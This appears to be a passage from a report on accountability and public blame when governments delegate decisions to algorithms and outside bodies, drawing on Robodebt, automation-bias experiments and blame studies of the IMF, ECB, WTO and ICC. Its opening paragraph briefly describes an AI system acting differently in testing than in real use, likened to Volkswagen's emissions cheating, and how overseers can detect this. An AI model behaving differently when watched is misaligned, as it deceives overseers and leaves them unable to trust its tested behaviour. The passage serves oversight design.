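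Researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. Overseers of an AI system can similarly sample its real decisions and replay real cases without marking them as tests. If the system approved 60% of applications in testing but approves only 45% of similar ones in use, the overseers have reason to investigate, even if every individual decision looks reasonable.

### The official who signs

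Many governments rely on a simpler safeguard, an official who reviews the system's output before it takes effect. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses an example from imperial China to explain why such review can turn into routine approval. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. Because no emperor could handle all the paperwork, secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject any draft, but then he had to work out a new answer, while approving it took only a stroke of the brush. In practice, the secretaries therefore made many of the decisions.

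An official who checks an AI system's draft faces the same imbalance. To verify the draft properly, the official has to go back to the original file and repeat much of the work that the system was supposed to save. Niu recommends logging what evidence the system showed the official, what it left out, which options it offered and what happened when the official disagreed. A government could also add deliberate errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons.

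Niu also suspects that efficient digital administration makes failures less visible to the public. In data from ten rich democracies for 2016 to 2024, a country was less likely to have any AI failure recorded in a public database after its government put more services online. But the sample is small, and Niu accepts that those governments may simply have been safer.

A separate worry is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it among pilots and medical staff. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants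 read that an algorithm had produced the scores, others read that consultants had, and both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

The researchers made the two kinds of evidence conflict, so that the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation. They then counted how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
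|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether an algorithm or a consultant had produced the score. The two groups of citizens treated algorithms and consultants about equally, but the civil servants trusted the algorithm less.

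The second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Among participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% followed the score when the teacher had a typical Dutch name, and 12.3% did when the name was El Amrani, which is common among people of Moroccan background. The researchers call this selective adherence: people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants.

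The evidence for selective adherence is suggestive but not firm. If the name made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and a gap this large in either direction about 8%. The comparison needed almost 800 people because each participant could judge only one version of the case, whereas the same test on an AI system would need only repeated runs.

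The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the low score for 5.0% of teachers with the Moroccan name and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who checked the flagged cases by hand did not correct the bias. Many of the civil servants mentioned the scandal in their answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination, though some may just have wanted to look fair in a survey linked to the government.

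These results show that people can resist an algorithm when they see contrary evidence and have only one decision to make. A reviewer who has to clear 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each and may never look for contrary evidence. Repeated use could also build trust in the algorithm. The experiments therefore don't rule out Niu's routine approval. The childcare scandal shows that human review can fail badly.

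### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt program demanded that people repay welfare debts that many of them did not owe. It used no machine learning. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, a public inquiry described it as an extremely rigid set of rules that stayed in place until somebody changed them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program worked. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the program inferred that they had under-reported. It then invited them to prove otherwise, and anyone who could not received a demand for repayment.

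For example, a student might receive benefits from July to December, correctly report no income, and then start a job in January that pays $2,000 a fortnight. The Australian tax year begins in July, so the student would earn $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would attribute $1,000 of unreported income to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned (the real rules were more complicated), it would calculate a debt of $6,500, even though the student owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

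According to the legal magazine LSJ, officials rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, it was usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. Robodebt removed those precautions to save labour. Information Age reports that the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year.

Welfare recipients therefore had to do the checking, and some had to find payslips from as far back as 2010. Under Robodebt, a decision stood by default unless the accused person, rather than an official, stepped in. People who had lost their records, did not understand the letter or were too ill to respond could end up with a debt because they did not reply. The New Daily (2023) reports that more than $750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people.

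All three parts of accountability failed, even though averaging only required dividing by 26. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016 the program faced public criticism, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled that inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the program complied with the law, and the program continued.

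Tribunals that heard individual appeals did better because they could examine the calculation for themselves. They ruled against averaging many times, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the program continued. A ruling for one person did not compel the department to stop doing the same to others. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after its own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the process broke the law.

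Niu argues that the automated system shielded ministers from the suffering it caused. But newspapers were reporting on the program by the end of 2016, so a lack of warning cannot fully explain why it lasted three more years. A gap in ability of the kind Rost fears cannot fully explain this either. The Ombudsman depended on the department for the legal history, which the department's officials concealed.

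Consequences for individuals came late. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It referred neither of the two for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the commission were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. They included a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, access for independent experts to the underlying rules and algorithms, a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. With access to the rules, an outside expert could have spotted the averaging quickly, but would not have seen the 2014 legal advice, which the Ombudsman could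 get only from the department.

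## Whom the public blames when a delegated decision goes wrong

The inquiry into Robodebt reported eight years after the program began. Newspapers assign blame much sooner, and a minister can lose votes or a job before anyone has read the files. If governments could shift that blame by delegating decisions, they would escape one of the few checks that needs no auditors or lawyers.

Many political scientists have assumed that governments can reduce the blame they receive for a policy by delegating it, through either blame shifting or blame obfuscation. In blame shifting, people are angry about the policy but direct their anger at the agent instead of the government that delegated. In blame obfuscation, delegation makes the policy so little noticed, or so hard to trace, that less blame arises at all. For example, if a government lets an outside body choose which hospitals to close, the public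 might blame that body (shifting) or barely hear about the closures (obfuscation).

Some lawyers and ethicists similarly worry that an official who follows an algorithm's bad recommendation will blame the software, while one who rejects a good recommendation will have no excuse.

Surveys in 17 Latin American countries gave the belief some early support. People often blamed international and private actors for economic policy, especially in countries with large foreign debts. But such surveys cannot show whether politicians had shifted the blame or citizens had noticed that foreign lenders influenced policy. Researchers have since counted accusations in newspapers and run experiments to find out.

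### Independent agents and outside agents

One group of researchers argued that shifting blame and obfuscating it depend on different features of the agent. An agent that is independent of the government should attract blame, because ministers can plausibly say that the decision was not theirs. Opposition politicians who blame the ministers anyway risk looking dishonest. An agent outside the government altogether, such as a private firm or a foreign authority, should reduce the total amount of blame, because journalists and opposition parties watch it less closely and it often has to disclose less.

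The researchers tested this on two EU policies that were transferred from one authority to another. They searched seven newspapers (two each from Germany, France and Austria, plus *The Guardian*) and found 348 articles containing 424 statements that held a named actor responsible. For each policy, they compared the 12 months after one decision to delegate with the 12 months after a later one.

The first policy was rescuing euro countries that could not pay their debts. From May 2010 governments used rescue funds that they largely controlled, and from July 2012 they relied more on the ECB and its promise to buy bonds. The second was policing the EU's sea borders. Governments at first relied on Frontex, the EU's border agency, and from February 2017 they increasingly left the work to Libya's coast guard, which they supported with money, equipment and training.

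| Policy and agent | Statements of blame | Aimed at EU governments | Aimed at the ECB or Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt rescue, governments' own funds | 112 | 69 (62%) | 9 (8%) |
| Debt rescue, larger role for the ECB | 89 | 30 (34%) | 38 (43%) |
| Border control, Frontex | 164 | 63 (38%) | 2 (1%) |
| Border control, Libya's coast guard | 59 | 18 (31%) | 18 (31%) |

Accusations against governments fell by more than half in both cases, but for different reasons. In the debt crisis, governments would have received 55 accusations in the second period if they had kept their 62% share of the smaller total. They received 30, so most of the drop came from people accusing others instead. In border control, the same calculation gives 23, close to the actual 18, so nearly all of the drop came from there being fewer accusations overall.

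Politicians behaved much as the theory predicts. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, criticised the ECB, and so did an opposition politician who might have been expected to attack the government. In the Libyan case, ministers had little need to accuse the coast guard because their opponents were not pressing them. Newspapers still reported migrants' suffering at sea, but more often without naming anyone responsible.

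One weakness is that both crises eased over time, so there may have been less to complain about. The researchers reply that the number of accusations hardly changed in the debt crisis, even as it eased. This helps, but the two crises may have eased at different rates. The study also left out Greek and Italian newspapers, whose readers felt these policies most.

In the ECB figures, people who blamed the bank may have been describing events correctly, since it did take on more of the rescue. If so, governments were blamed less because they had given up some of the work, not because they had fooled anyone.

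An AI system can be external to the government without being independent of it. If a tax ministry writes its own software and can change it at will, the software is neither independent nor external, so the theory predicts little relief from blame. If a private company builds and runs the software, it is external even if the ministry can overrule every decision, and the theory predicts that fewer people will pay attention when something goes wrong.

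### Deadlock, bad policy and broken promises

The type of failure also affects who gets the blame. In a related study, researchers coded 574 statements about four EU failures in eight newspapers from Germany, France, Austria and the United Kingdom. They compared how often people blamed individual governments with how often people blamed the EU or its members as a group.

| Case | What went wrong | Blame aimed at individual governments |
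|---|---|---|
| Libya's civil war, 2011 | The EU could not agree on a response | 57% |
| Sanctions on Russia, 2014 | Critics found the joint policy too weak or too costly | 31% |
| Emissions trading | The joint scheme failed to limit emissions effectively | 14% |
| National climate plans | Some governments fell short of joint targets | 53% |

When one government blocks a decision or breaks an agreement, the others have good reason to blame it publicly. Many accusations over Libya were about Germany, which had abstained in the United Nations vote on intervention. When governments adopt a bad policy together, each can say that it had to compromise, and outsiders find it hard to tell who wanted what. Newspapers in three of the four countries followed this pattern, but British newspapers did not clearly do so.

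Governments may therefore prefer to agree on a weak joint policy that they don't expect to work, because each will be blamed less for the policy's later failure than for an open deadlock now.

Blame for decisions involving AI could follow the same pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this. If a minister rejects a flood-warning system's recommendation to evacuate, reporters will know who made the decision. Responsibility is harder to assign when the system fails to give a warning and its thresholds were set jointly by five ministries and a contractor, because each can blame the others.

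### Telling voters that the IMF is to blame

Newspaper counts record what people say in public, but to learn how reading affects people's beliefs, researchers have to vary what they read. *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (Abouharb, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024 with 1,946 Kenyans recruited through Facebook. Kenya was borrowing from the IMF at the time, and its government was raising taxes and cutting fuel subsidies.

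Each participant read one of three invented articles, laid out like stories from a leading Kenyan newspaper. The first described the government's plans for more reforms. The second added that the IMF had demanded the reforms and that the government had little choice. The third also reported that the opposition blamed President William Ruto.

The second article made people hold the IMF more responsible, by 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). However, they held President Ruto just as responsible as readers of the first article did.

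The researchers also had people choose one main culprit, and the share who named Ruto fell by at least 12 percentage points. The two results are compatible. Someone might rate Ruto's responsibility at 8 out of 10 and the IMF's at 5, then rate Ruto at 8 and the IMF at 9 after reading the article. This person would now name the IMF as the main culprit but blame Ruto as much as before. If the researchers had asked only for the main culprit, the blame would have appeared to shift away from Ruto.

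The second article did raise support for Ruto slightly, by about 7% of a standard deviation on an index of approval and voting intention. Among readers of the third article, the gain was roughly half as large and not distinguishable from zero. A government that blames the IMF can therefore expect the opposition to undo much of the benefit, at least where the opposition is free to speak.

These were reactions to one short article, and months of repetition might have a larger effect. Ruto was also hard to portray as an unwilling reformer, because he had come to support the reforms publicly. A leader who had visibly fought the IMF might be more convincing.

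A second experiment, in Pakistan in June 2023, tested both open accusation of the IMF and silence, in which a government says nothing and hopes that others will blame the IMF. Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) report in *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* that neither strategy shifted responsibility to the IMF. This surprised them because they had considered Pakistan a typical place for such tactics to work.

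### A bank bailout under European supervision

In the IMF experiments, governments made statements to avoid blame. Delegation might also protect governments that say nothing, because voters know that someone else was in charge. *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,724 German adults in the summer of 2024.

Participants compared pairs of invented political parties. Each description listed whether the party was in government and its positions on the economy, social values and the EU. It also described events before an election, including whether taxpayers had paid to rescue banks and whether German or EU authorities mainly supervised those banks. The researchers varied all these details at random, and the main analysis covered 25,700 party descriptions.

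Sadeh and colleagues found no evidence that governing parties lose less support after a bailout when they have delegated supervision to the EU. They report that a bailout reduces a governing party's support by 12 to 18 percent, but those figures are model coefficients and correspond to roughly five to seven percentage points. When the EU dominated supervision, the estimated loss was about three points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

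Lost support is only a rough measure of blame here. Opposition parties also lost support when their description included a bailout, if anything more than governing parties did. Some participants may have been reacting to a gloomy story as a whole rather than judging who caused the trouble.

Germany was also a hard place to find an effect. Its national bank supervisor is formally independent of the government, so moving supervision to the EU replaces one independent body with another. Sadeh and colleagues chose the country partly for this reason, since blame shifting that appeared in Germany would probably appear elsewhere too. But finding none in Germany would not rule it out elsewhere, because voters in a country where ministers had controlled the supervisor might react differently.

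Governing parties that opposed the EU did worse after a bailout under EU supervision than after one under national supervision. The researchers suspect that supporters of these parties resent them for accepting the transfer of power. But they compared many subgroups, so this difference may be due to chance.

### Leaders who defend the IMF

Heads of government do not often blame the IMF in their speeches, which suggests that blaming an international body brings no easy rewards. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in seven countries during nine large IMF programmes between 1997 and 2023. They found 824 statements about the IMF and sorted them by hand into blame, defence and neutral remarks. Neutral remarks were the most common, and defences outnumbered accusations. About one statement in eight blamed the Fund.

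Leaders have reasons not to attack the IMF. A government in an IMF programme needs the next instalment of its loan and needs private investors to believe it will carry out the reforms, and attacking the IMF puts both at risk. Governments with larger foreign debts and larger IMF loans were more likely to defend it.

Left-wing governments were more critical of the IMF, probably because their supporters dislike spending cuts most. Néstor Kirchner of Argentina and Alexis Tsipras of Greece blamed the IMF in more than 60% of their statements about it. Kirchner's share rose from 43% in 2003 to 74% in 2005. By then Argentina was close to repaying the IMF early, so he had less to lose by attacking it.

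Governments also blamed the IMF more often when they had inherited a programme (26% of their statements) than when they had signed it themselves (8%). A leader who agreed to the terms cannot easily present them as someone else's idea. Ministers who launch an AI system may find it similarly hard to disown, and their successors would be freer to criticise it.

Speeches show what leaders chose to say, not whether it worked. The seven countries are also not typical, because the researchers picked very large programmes for which they could find speeches. Still, the pattern fits the Kenyan experiment, because attacking the IMF has a clear downside and an uncertain benefit if voters keep blaming the president anyway.

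The IMF can also respond to blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl's *No Defenseless Scapegoats! Blame Avoidance Strategies of International Organizations* describes officials of international bodies who sometimes ignore accusations but at other times obscure their own part in a failure or criticise the member governments. An AI system has no press office or reputation to protect, but the company that supplies it has both, and could reply that officials used the product in a way it had warned against.

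### A judge who follows an algorithm

American researchers tested the worry about algorithms with an invented court case. A judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison, and the driver later kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident.

The researchers varied how the judge reached the decision. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed the advice or rejected it. In 2021 and 2022, about 2,800 people each read one version and rated how much they blamed the judge.

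The judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect if algorithms protect officials. Compared with deciding alone, blame rose by 9% of the length of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm, and by 6% when the judge rejected its advice to imprison the driver. As in Kenya, participants blamed both parties, and blaming the algorithm did not lead them to blame the judge less.

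The source of the advice made no clear difference, so participants seem to have treated the algorithm much like the probation officer. The effects were small and did not change how many people would vote for the judge.

In March 2022 the researchers ran a second study with 1,423 new participants and three versions of the story. Blame was again slightly higher when the judge had used the algorithm, but this time the difference could be due to chance. With about 470 people per version, and answers as spread out as in the first study, the second study would probably detect a difference of 6% of the scale but would usually miss one of 3%, so it cannot rule out a small effect. A large protective effect is unlikely, since blame was higher with the algorithm in both studies.

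The second study also offered an explanation. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who said so blamed the judge more. They seem to have regarded following the algorithm as a failure to do the job. This kind of analysis can mislead, because people may blame the judge first and look for a reason afterwards.

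Participants disagreed about how much to blame the judge who rejected the algorithm's advice. Those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than those with the least trust did. Many of the others thought it reasonable to ignore the software. The fear that officials will be blamed especially harshly for overruling an algorithm may therefore be justified only where the public trusts experts a great deal.

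Officials may follow an algorithm's advice because they fear blame. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from a risk-scoring program made judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. The researcher who found this suspects that judges expect to be blamed less if they followed the recommendation and a released defendant commits a crime. Judges might also find the advice useful. But if they follow it for protection, the experiments suggest that it protects them little.

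### Punishment in the laboratory

Some laboratory experiments with real money find that delegating a decision shifts blame. In an early experiment that involved no machines, a player could split points equally among four people, with 5 each, or choose a split of 9, 9, 1 and 1 that favoured the player and a partner. The player could also leave the choice to the partner. When the partner then chose the unfair split, the two people who received 1 point mainly punished the partner.

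A later experiment let people delegate to another person or to a machine. As critics of algorithms fear, those who chose a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who chose a person when the result harmed someone else.

The difference from the court case may exist because people expect judges, as public officials, to think for themselves, while a player in a laboratory has no such duty. The judge also received only advice and made the final decision, whereas the players delegated the decision completely. If full delegation is what protects people from blame, an official might escape more of it by using a binding AI system than by using an advisory one.

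The comparisons also differ. In the laboratory, the researchers asked whether a machine protects people from blame better than a human delegate does. In the court case, the main comparison was with a judge who had no advice. A machine could protect someone better than a human delegate and still leave them with as much blame as if they had acted alone.

### In-house software and outside suppliers

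*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,483 participants in the Netherlands. The experiment mainly tested whether people hold a public organisation less responsible for discrimination in its services when an algorithm is at fault than when a person is.

Participants blamed public organisations no less for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. The childcare benefits scandal may have made people in the Netherlands unusually alert to the problem, so the result might be weaker in countries without such an experience.

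Participants held the organisation more responsible for discrimination when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. A public body could therefore reduce its share of the blame by buying a system rather than building one, even if both would treat people the same way.

This resembles the Libyan case, where governments also relied on an outsider, but the two findings concern different steps. In border control, governments kept a similar share of the blame, but there was much less blame overall because fewer people made accusations. The Dutch participants all knew about the discrimination, and they judged the organisation more mildly if the software came from outside. Both effects could occur together with a real system. If a supplier's involvement halved the number of accusations and also cut the public body's share of the blame from 60% to 40%, the body would receive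 a third of the blame it otherwise would.

Both literatures suggest that using an outside supplier may weaken responsibility more than delegation itself does. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one pair of newspaper samples and one survey experiment. It matters because public agencies often buy their algorithms. In the United States, private companies have developed most of the algorithms that agencies use, partly because agencies cannot afford enough software engineers. A private company also developed COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case.

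The milder judgement may be fair if the supplier hid a fault that no reasonable test would have found, because the public body is then less to blame. But the body still chose the supplier, wrote the contract and decided how much testing to pay for. A welfare office that bought a system without asking for its error rates has made its own mistake, which people may overlook if they hear only that "the contractor's software failed".

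The researchers who counted the newspaper statements conclude that governments that delegate to independent or external agents should add some other form of accountability to make up for the lost blame. For purchased AI, a government could name an official to answer for each system, regardless of who built it, and publish the contract and test results. The United Arab Emirates already has a form of the first measure, since ministers and heads of entities lead the conversion teams. This does not ensure that citizens there would learn of a failure.

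### What invented cases leave out

The experiments on algorithms offer little evidence about how people assign blame when an algorithm's decision is binding. In the court case, the judge could always have said no, and participants blamed the judge partly for not thinking independently. When a German tax office issues an assessment entirely by computer, no official has looked at the file, so nobody has failed to think independently in the way the judge did. Participants asked about such a case might blame whoever decided to automate the work, perhaps more harshly because that person gave up all judgement in advance. Or they might feel that no one is to blame, whether or not someone is in fact responsible.

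Blame is even harder to predict when someone accepts a default. If a Spanish police officer leaves a computer's low risk rating in place, it is unclear whether the officer has made a decision. People often judge a harmful omission more mildly than a harmful act, which would favour the officer. But the officer could have raised the rating, just as the judge could have imprisoned the driver.

An invented case also describes a single visible disaster, whereas AI systems in government are more likely to make thousands of small errors, such as benefit payments that are $30 too low. No single error would make the news, and many recipients would never know they had been underpaid. An experiment that tells participants about the failure and its cause cannot detect blame obfuscation, because participants already know what would otherwise be hidden from them.

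Survey respondents risk nothing by assigning blame, and they do so without political argument. In real life, ministers defend themselves, opponents reply, suppliers hire lawyers and some people protest. The Kenyan result suggests that these exchanges matter, because a single reply from the opposition removed much of the president's small gain. The court experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when few participants had used an AI system that could explain its advice in ordinary language. People who now consult one every day may find it more reasonable for a judge to do so, or may be more aware of its mistakes.

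One larger experiment could close some of these gaps. Researchers could describe the same error with software in an advisory, default or binding role, test each role with software built in-house and software from a supplier, and add a version in which an official decides alone. Participants should rate each actor's blame separately, because asking only who is most to blame can suggest that blame has shifted when it has not. The experiment would need about 640 people for each of the seven versions, or about 4,500 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5% of the rating scale.

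Testing for obfuscation requires evidence from outside the survey. If several cities automate parking fines in different years, researchers could compare the number of wrongful fines each city later cancels with the number of complaints and news reports. If complaints fell while the number of wrongful fines stayed the same, that would suggest automation had made the errors harder to see.

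## Backlash against named officials

People may notice a bad decision and know whom to blame for it without anything changing. A retired teacher in Athens who loses a fifth of a pension can complain to friends for years. Discontent usually turns into political action when people can see the decision and have a person or an office to attack. They also need a politician who takes up their cause and can overrule the expert body or hurt it, for example by refusing to appoint its members, cutting its funds or withdrawing from it.

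The Basel Committee lacks most of the conditions for this kind of backlash. Its capital rules influence what banks charge for loans, but few borrowers could name its chair, so no politician would win many votes by attacking it. Public anger matters less if one government already has strong leverage over the institution, as the United States did at the WTO.

### The troika in Athens

From 2010 the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF, which Greeks called the troika, sent joint teams to Athens to check whether Greece was meeting the conditions of its loans. Each loan instalment depended on a review, so television crews followed the inspectors from ministry to ministry. Poul Thomsen, the Danish economist who led the IMF's team, often appeared on the news. In February 2012 a Greek police union threatened to issue arrest warrants for Thomsen and the heads of the other two teams, whom it accused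 of blackmail and of undermining democracy. The threat was symbolic, since only a judge could authorise a warrant.

Greek voters could remove their own politicians but not Thomsen, whom the IMF promoted in 2014. The centre-left party PASOK, which had signed the first loan, won 44% of the vote in 2009, 13% in May 2012 and less than 5% in January 2015. Attacks on the IMF may even have added to the anger at Greek politicians. In *Populism and Voter Attitudes Toward International Organizations*, Kaya, Handlin and Günaydin (2020) found in an experiment in Greece that such attacks lowered the IMF's share of the blame relative to the national government's, perhaps because they reminded people that their own government had let the IMF in.

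Alexis Tsipras's left-wing party, Syriza, won the January 2015 election on a promise to end austerity and the troika's inspections. Five days later the new finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, announced that the government would not work with the troika. The lenders made symbolic concessions. They began to call themselves "the institutions", and their senior officials met the Greeks in Brussels instead of in Athens ministries. But Greece still needed their money. In August 2015 Tsipras signed a third loan programme of up to €86 billion with more pension cuts and tax rises, and the inspectors soon returned to Athens.

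The new programme did require less saving at first. The old one required a budget surplus, before interest payments, of 3% of national income in 2015 and 4.5% in 2016. The new targets for those years were a deficit of 0.25% and a surplus of 0.5%. Backlash may have contributed to this change, but the economy had also weakened during the dispute, and the old targets were probably out of reach whoever governed. The Commission also published an assessment of the programme's social effects, which it had not done for the earlier loans.

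Some of the anger fell on Andreas Georgiou, a Greek official whose work had little to do with setting the loan terms. After two decades at the IMF, he took over Greece's statistics office in 2010 and reported a larger deficit for 2009 than the government had admitted. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the figures. Critics accused him of inflating them to justify austerity, and prosecutors pursued the case for years. In 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. The prosecution did not correct any policy, and it gave other statisticians a reason to avoid reporting unwelcome numbers.

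In Cyprus, a domestic expert was an easier target than the foreign lenders. The country's 2013 rescue made large bank depositors bear part of the cost. President Nicos Anastasiades had promised not to accept this but did so within weeks, saying the euro area's finance ministers had put a gun to his head. For *The 2013 Cypriot Banking Crisis and Blame Attribution*, Poullikka (2024) asked Cypriots to rank six possible culprits. They blamed the national central bank and the commercial banks most, ahead of both recent governments and the foreign lenders. The central bank's governor, Panicos Demetriades, resigned in 2014 after a long public quarrel with the government, while Anastasiades won re-election in 2018.

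Voters in both countries may have judged fairly, since Greece's crisis began with government borrowing and Cyprus's largely with its banks. Even so, Cypriot politicians could make the governor's job very unpleasant, while Greek politicians had less power over Thomsen, whose employer was in Washington.

### The WTO's empty appeals court

The American campaign against the WTO's Appellate Body began in May 2016, when the Obama administration refused a second term to one of the Body's judges, the South Korean law professor Seung Wha Chang, citing rulings he had helped write. Other governments protested that judges could hardly be independent if a government that disliked their rulings could end their careers. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, whoever the candidate was. It could do this alone because appointments require consensus. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two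 of the last three members ended, and the Body could no longer take new cases.

The United States complained that appeals took longer than the 90 days the rules allow, and that members of the WTO Appellate Body went on hearing cases after their terms had expired. It also complained that the Appellate Body treated its past rulings as precedents and read into the WTO agreements obligations that governments had never accepted.

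The last complaint was partly about anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that a foreign firm sells for less than it charges at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 for a steel coil at home and sells one coil in America for $90 and another for $110. On average it is not dumping. American officials often used a method called zeroing, which counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, so the firm appears to be dumping by 5% of its American sales. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, but the United States maintained that nothing in the agreement forbade it.

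Other governments shared some of these concerns, especially about delays. In a 2019 draft decision, New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, restated the 90-day limit and said that rulings do not create binding precedents. The United States had driven the backlash that led to this offer of reform, but it rejected the draft, arguing that repeating the rules was pointless until members understood why the Body had ignored them.

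In September 2026, the United States refused for the 100th time to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 24 November, Colombia made the 102nd proposal to start filling the seats, on behalf of 132 members. The United States again refused, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

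At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to judge additional American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, which blocks a first request but not a second. Even if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to a court with no judges, as it did in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

Some members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. Under this interim arrangement, arbitrators must decide only what is needed to settle the dispute and finish within 90 days, which addresses two of the American complaints. They met that deadline in their first case, about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe. The backlash therefore improved how some appeals work, but only for governments that had opposed the blockade, and it deprived everyone else of an appeals court.

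### Sanctions on judges and other officials

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Its 125 member countries elect its judges. The United States and Israel are not members, and the American government accuses the court of exceeding its mandate by issuing an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and by earlier investigating American soldiers in Afghanistan. The court says it may prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the suspect's nationality.

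A government outside the International Criminal Court cannot block its appointments or cut its budget, so the Trump administration has pressured the people who work there. By August 2026 it had imposed sanctions on nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution staff, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer* (2026). The sanctions freeze any US assets the officials hold, ban them and their families from entering the country, and cut them off from basic financial services. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. Three sanctioned judges sued the administration in June, as Reuters' *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026) reports.

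In October the administration sanctioned the court itself, having previously targeted individuals. Companies that provide services to the court could face penalties, according to The Straits Times' *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sanctions were designed to give member countries time to negotiate. They take effect on 7 April 2027, according to van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). The court had been preparing for months, replacing Microsoft programs with open-source ones and making new arrangements for banking and health insurance.

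Other international officials have faced similar measures. The United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the United Nations' independent expert on the Palestinian territories. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Breton had championed the EU's law on online platforms but left office in 2024. The ban could not change his decisions, so it served mainly to warn officials still in their posts.

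The pressure on the ICC has not yet changed the policy that provoked it. The court promised to carry on, and in the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* a committee of its member countries called for the immediate withdrawal of the sanctions. After Rubio began urging members to leave in the summer of 2026, Venezuela and Chad announced that they would, which brought the number of departures announced within a year to five. The timing fits American pressure but does not prove that it was the reason. (Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had announced theirs in September 2025.)

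American courts have limited the sanctions somewhat. On 23 November a federal judge ruled that the administration may not punish Americans for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC. Hurowitz (2026) notes in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory* that this ruling covers all Americans, while earlier ones had protected only the people who sued.

Sanctions of this kind could reach an AI system only through its engineers and suppliers, since the system itself has no credit card to cancel. The court took months to replace its office software. A customs service built around one American company's model might need much longer to replace it, so threatening that company would be a powerful way to pressure the service.

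### England's exam grades

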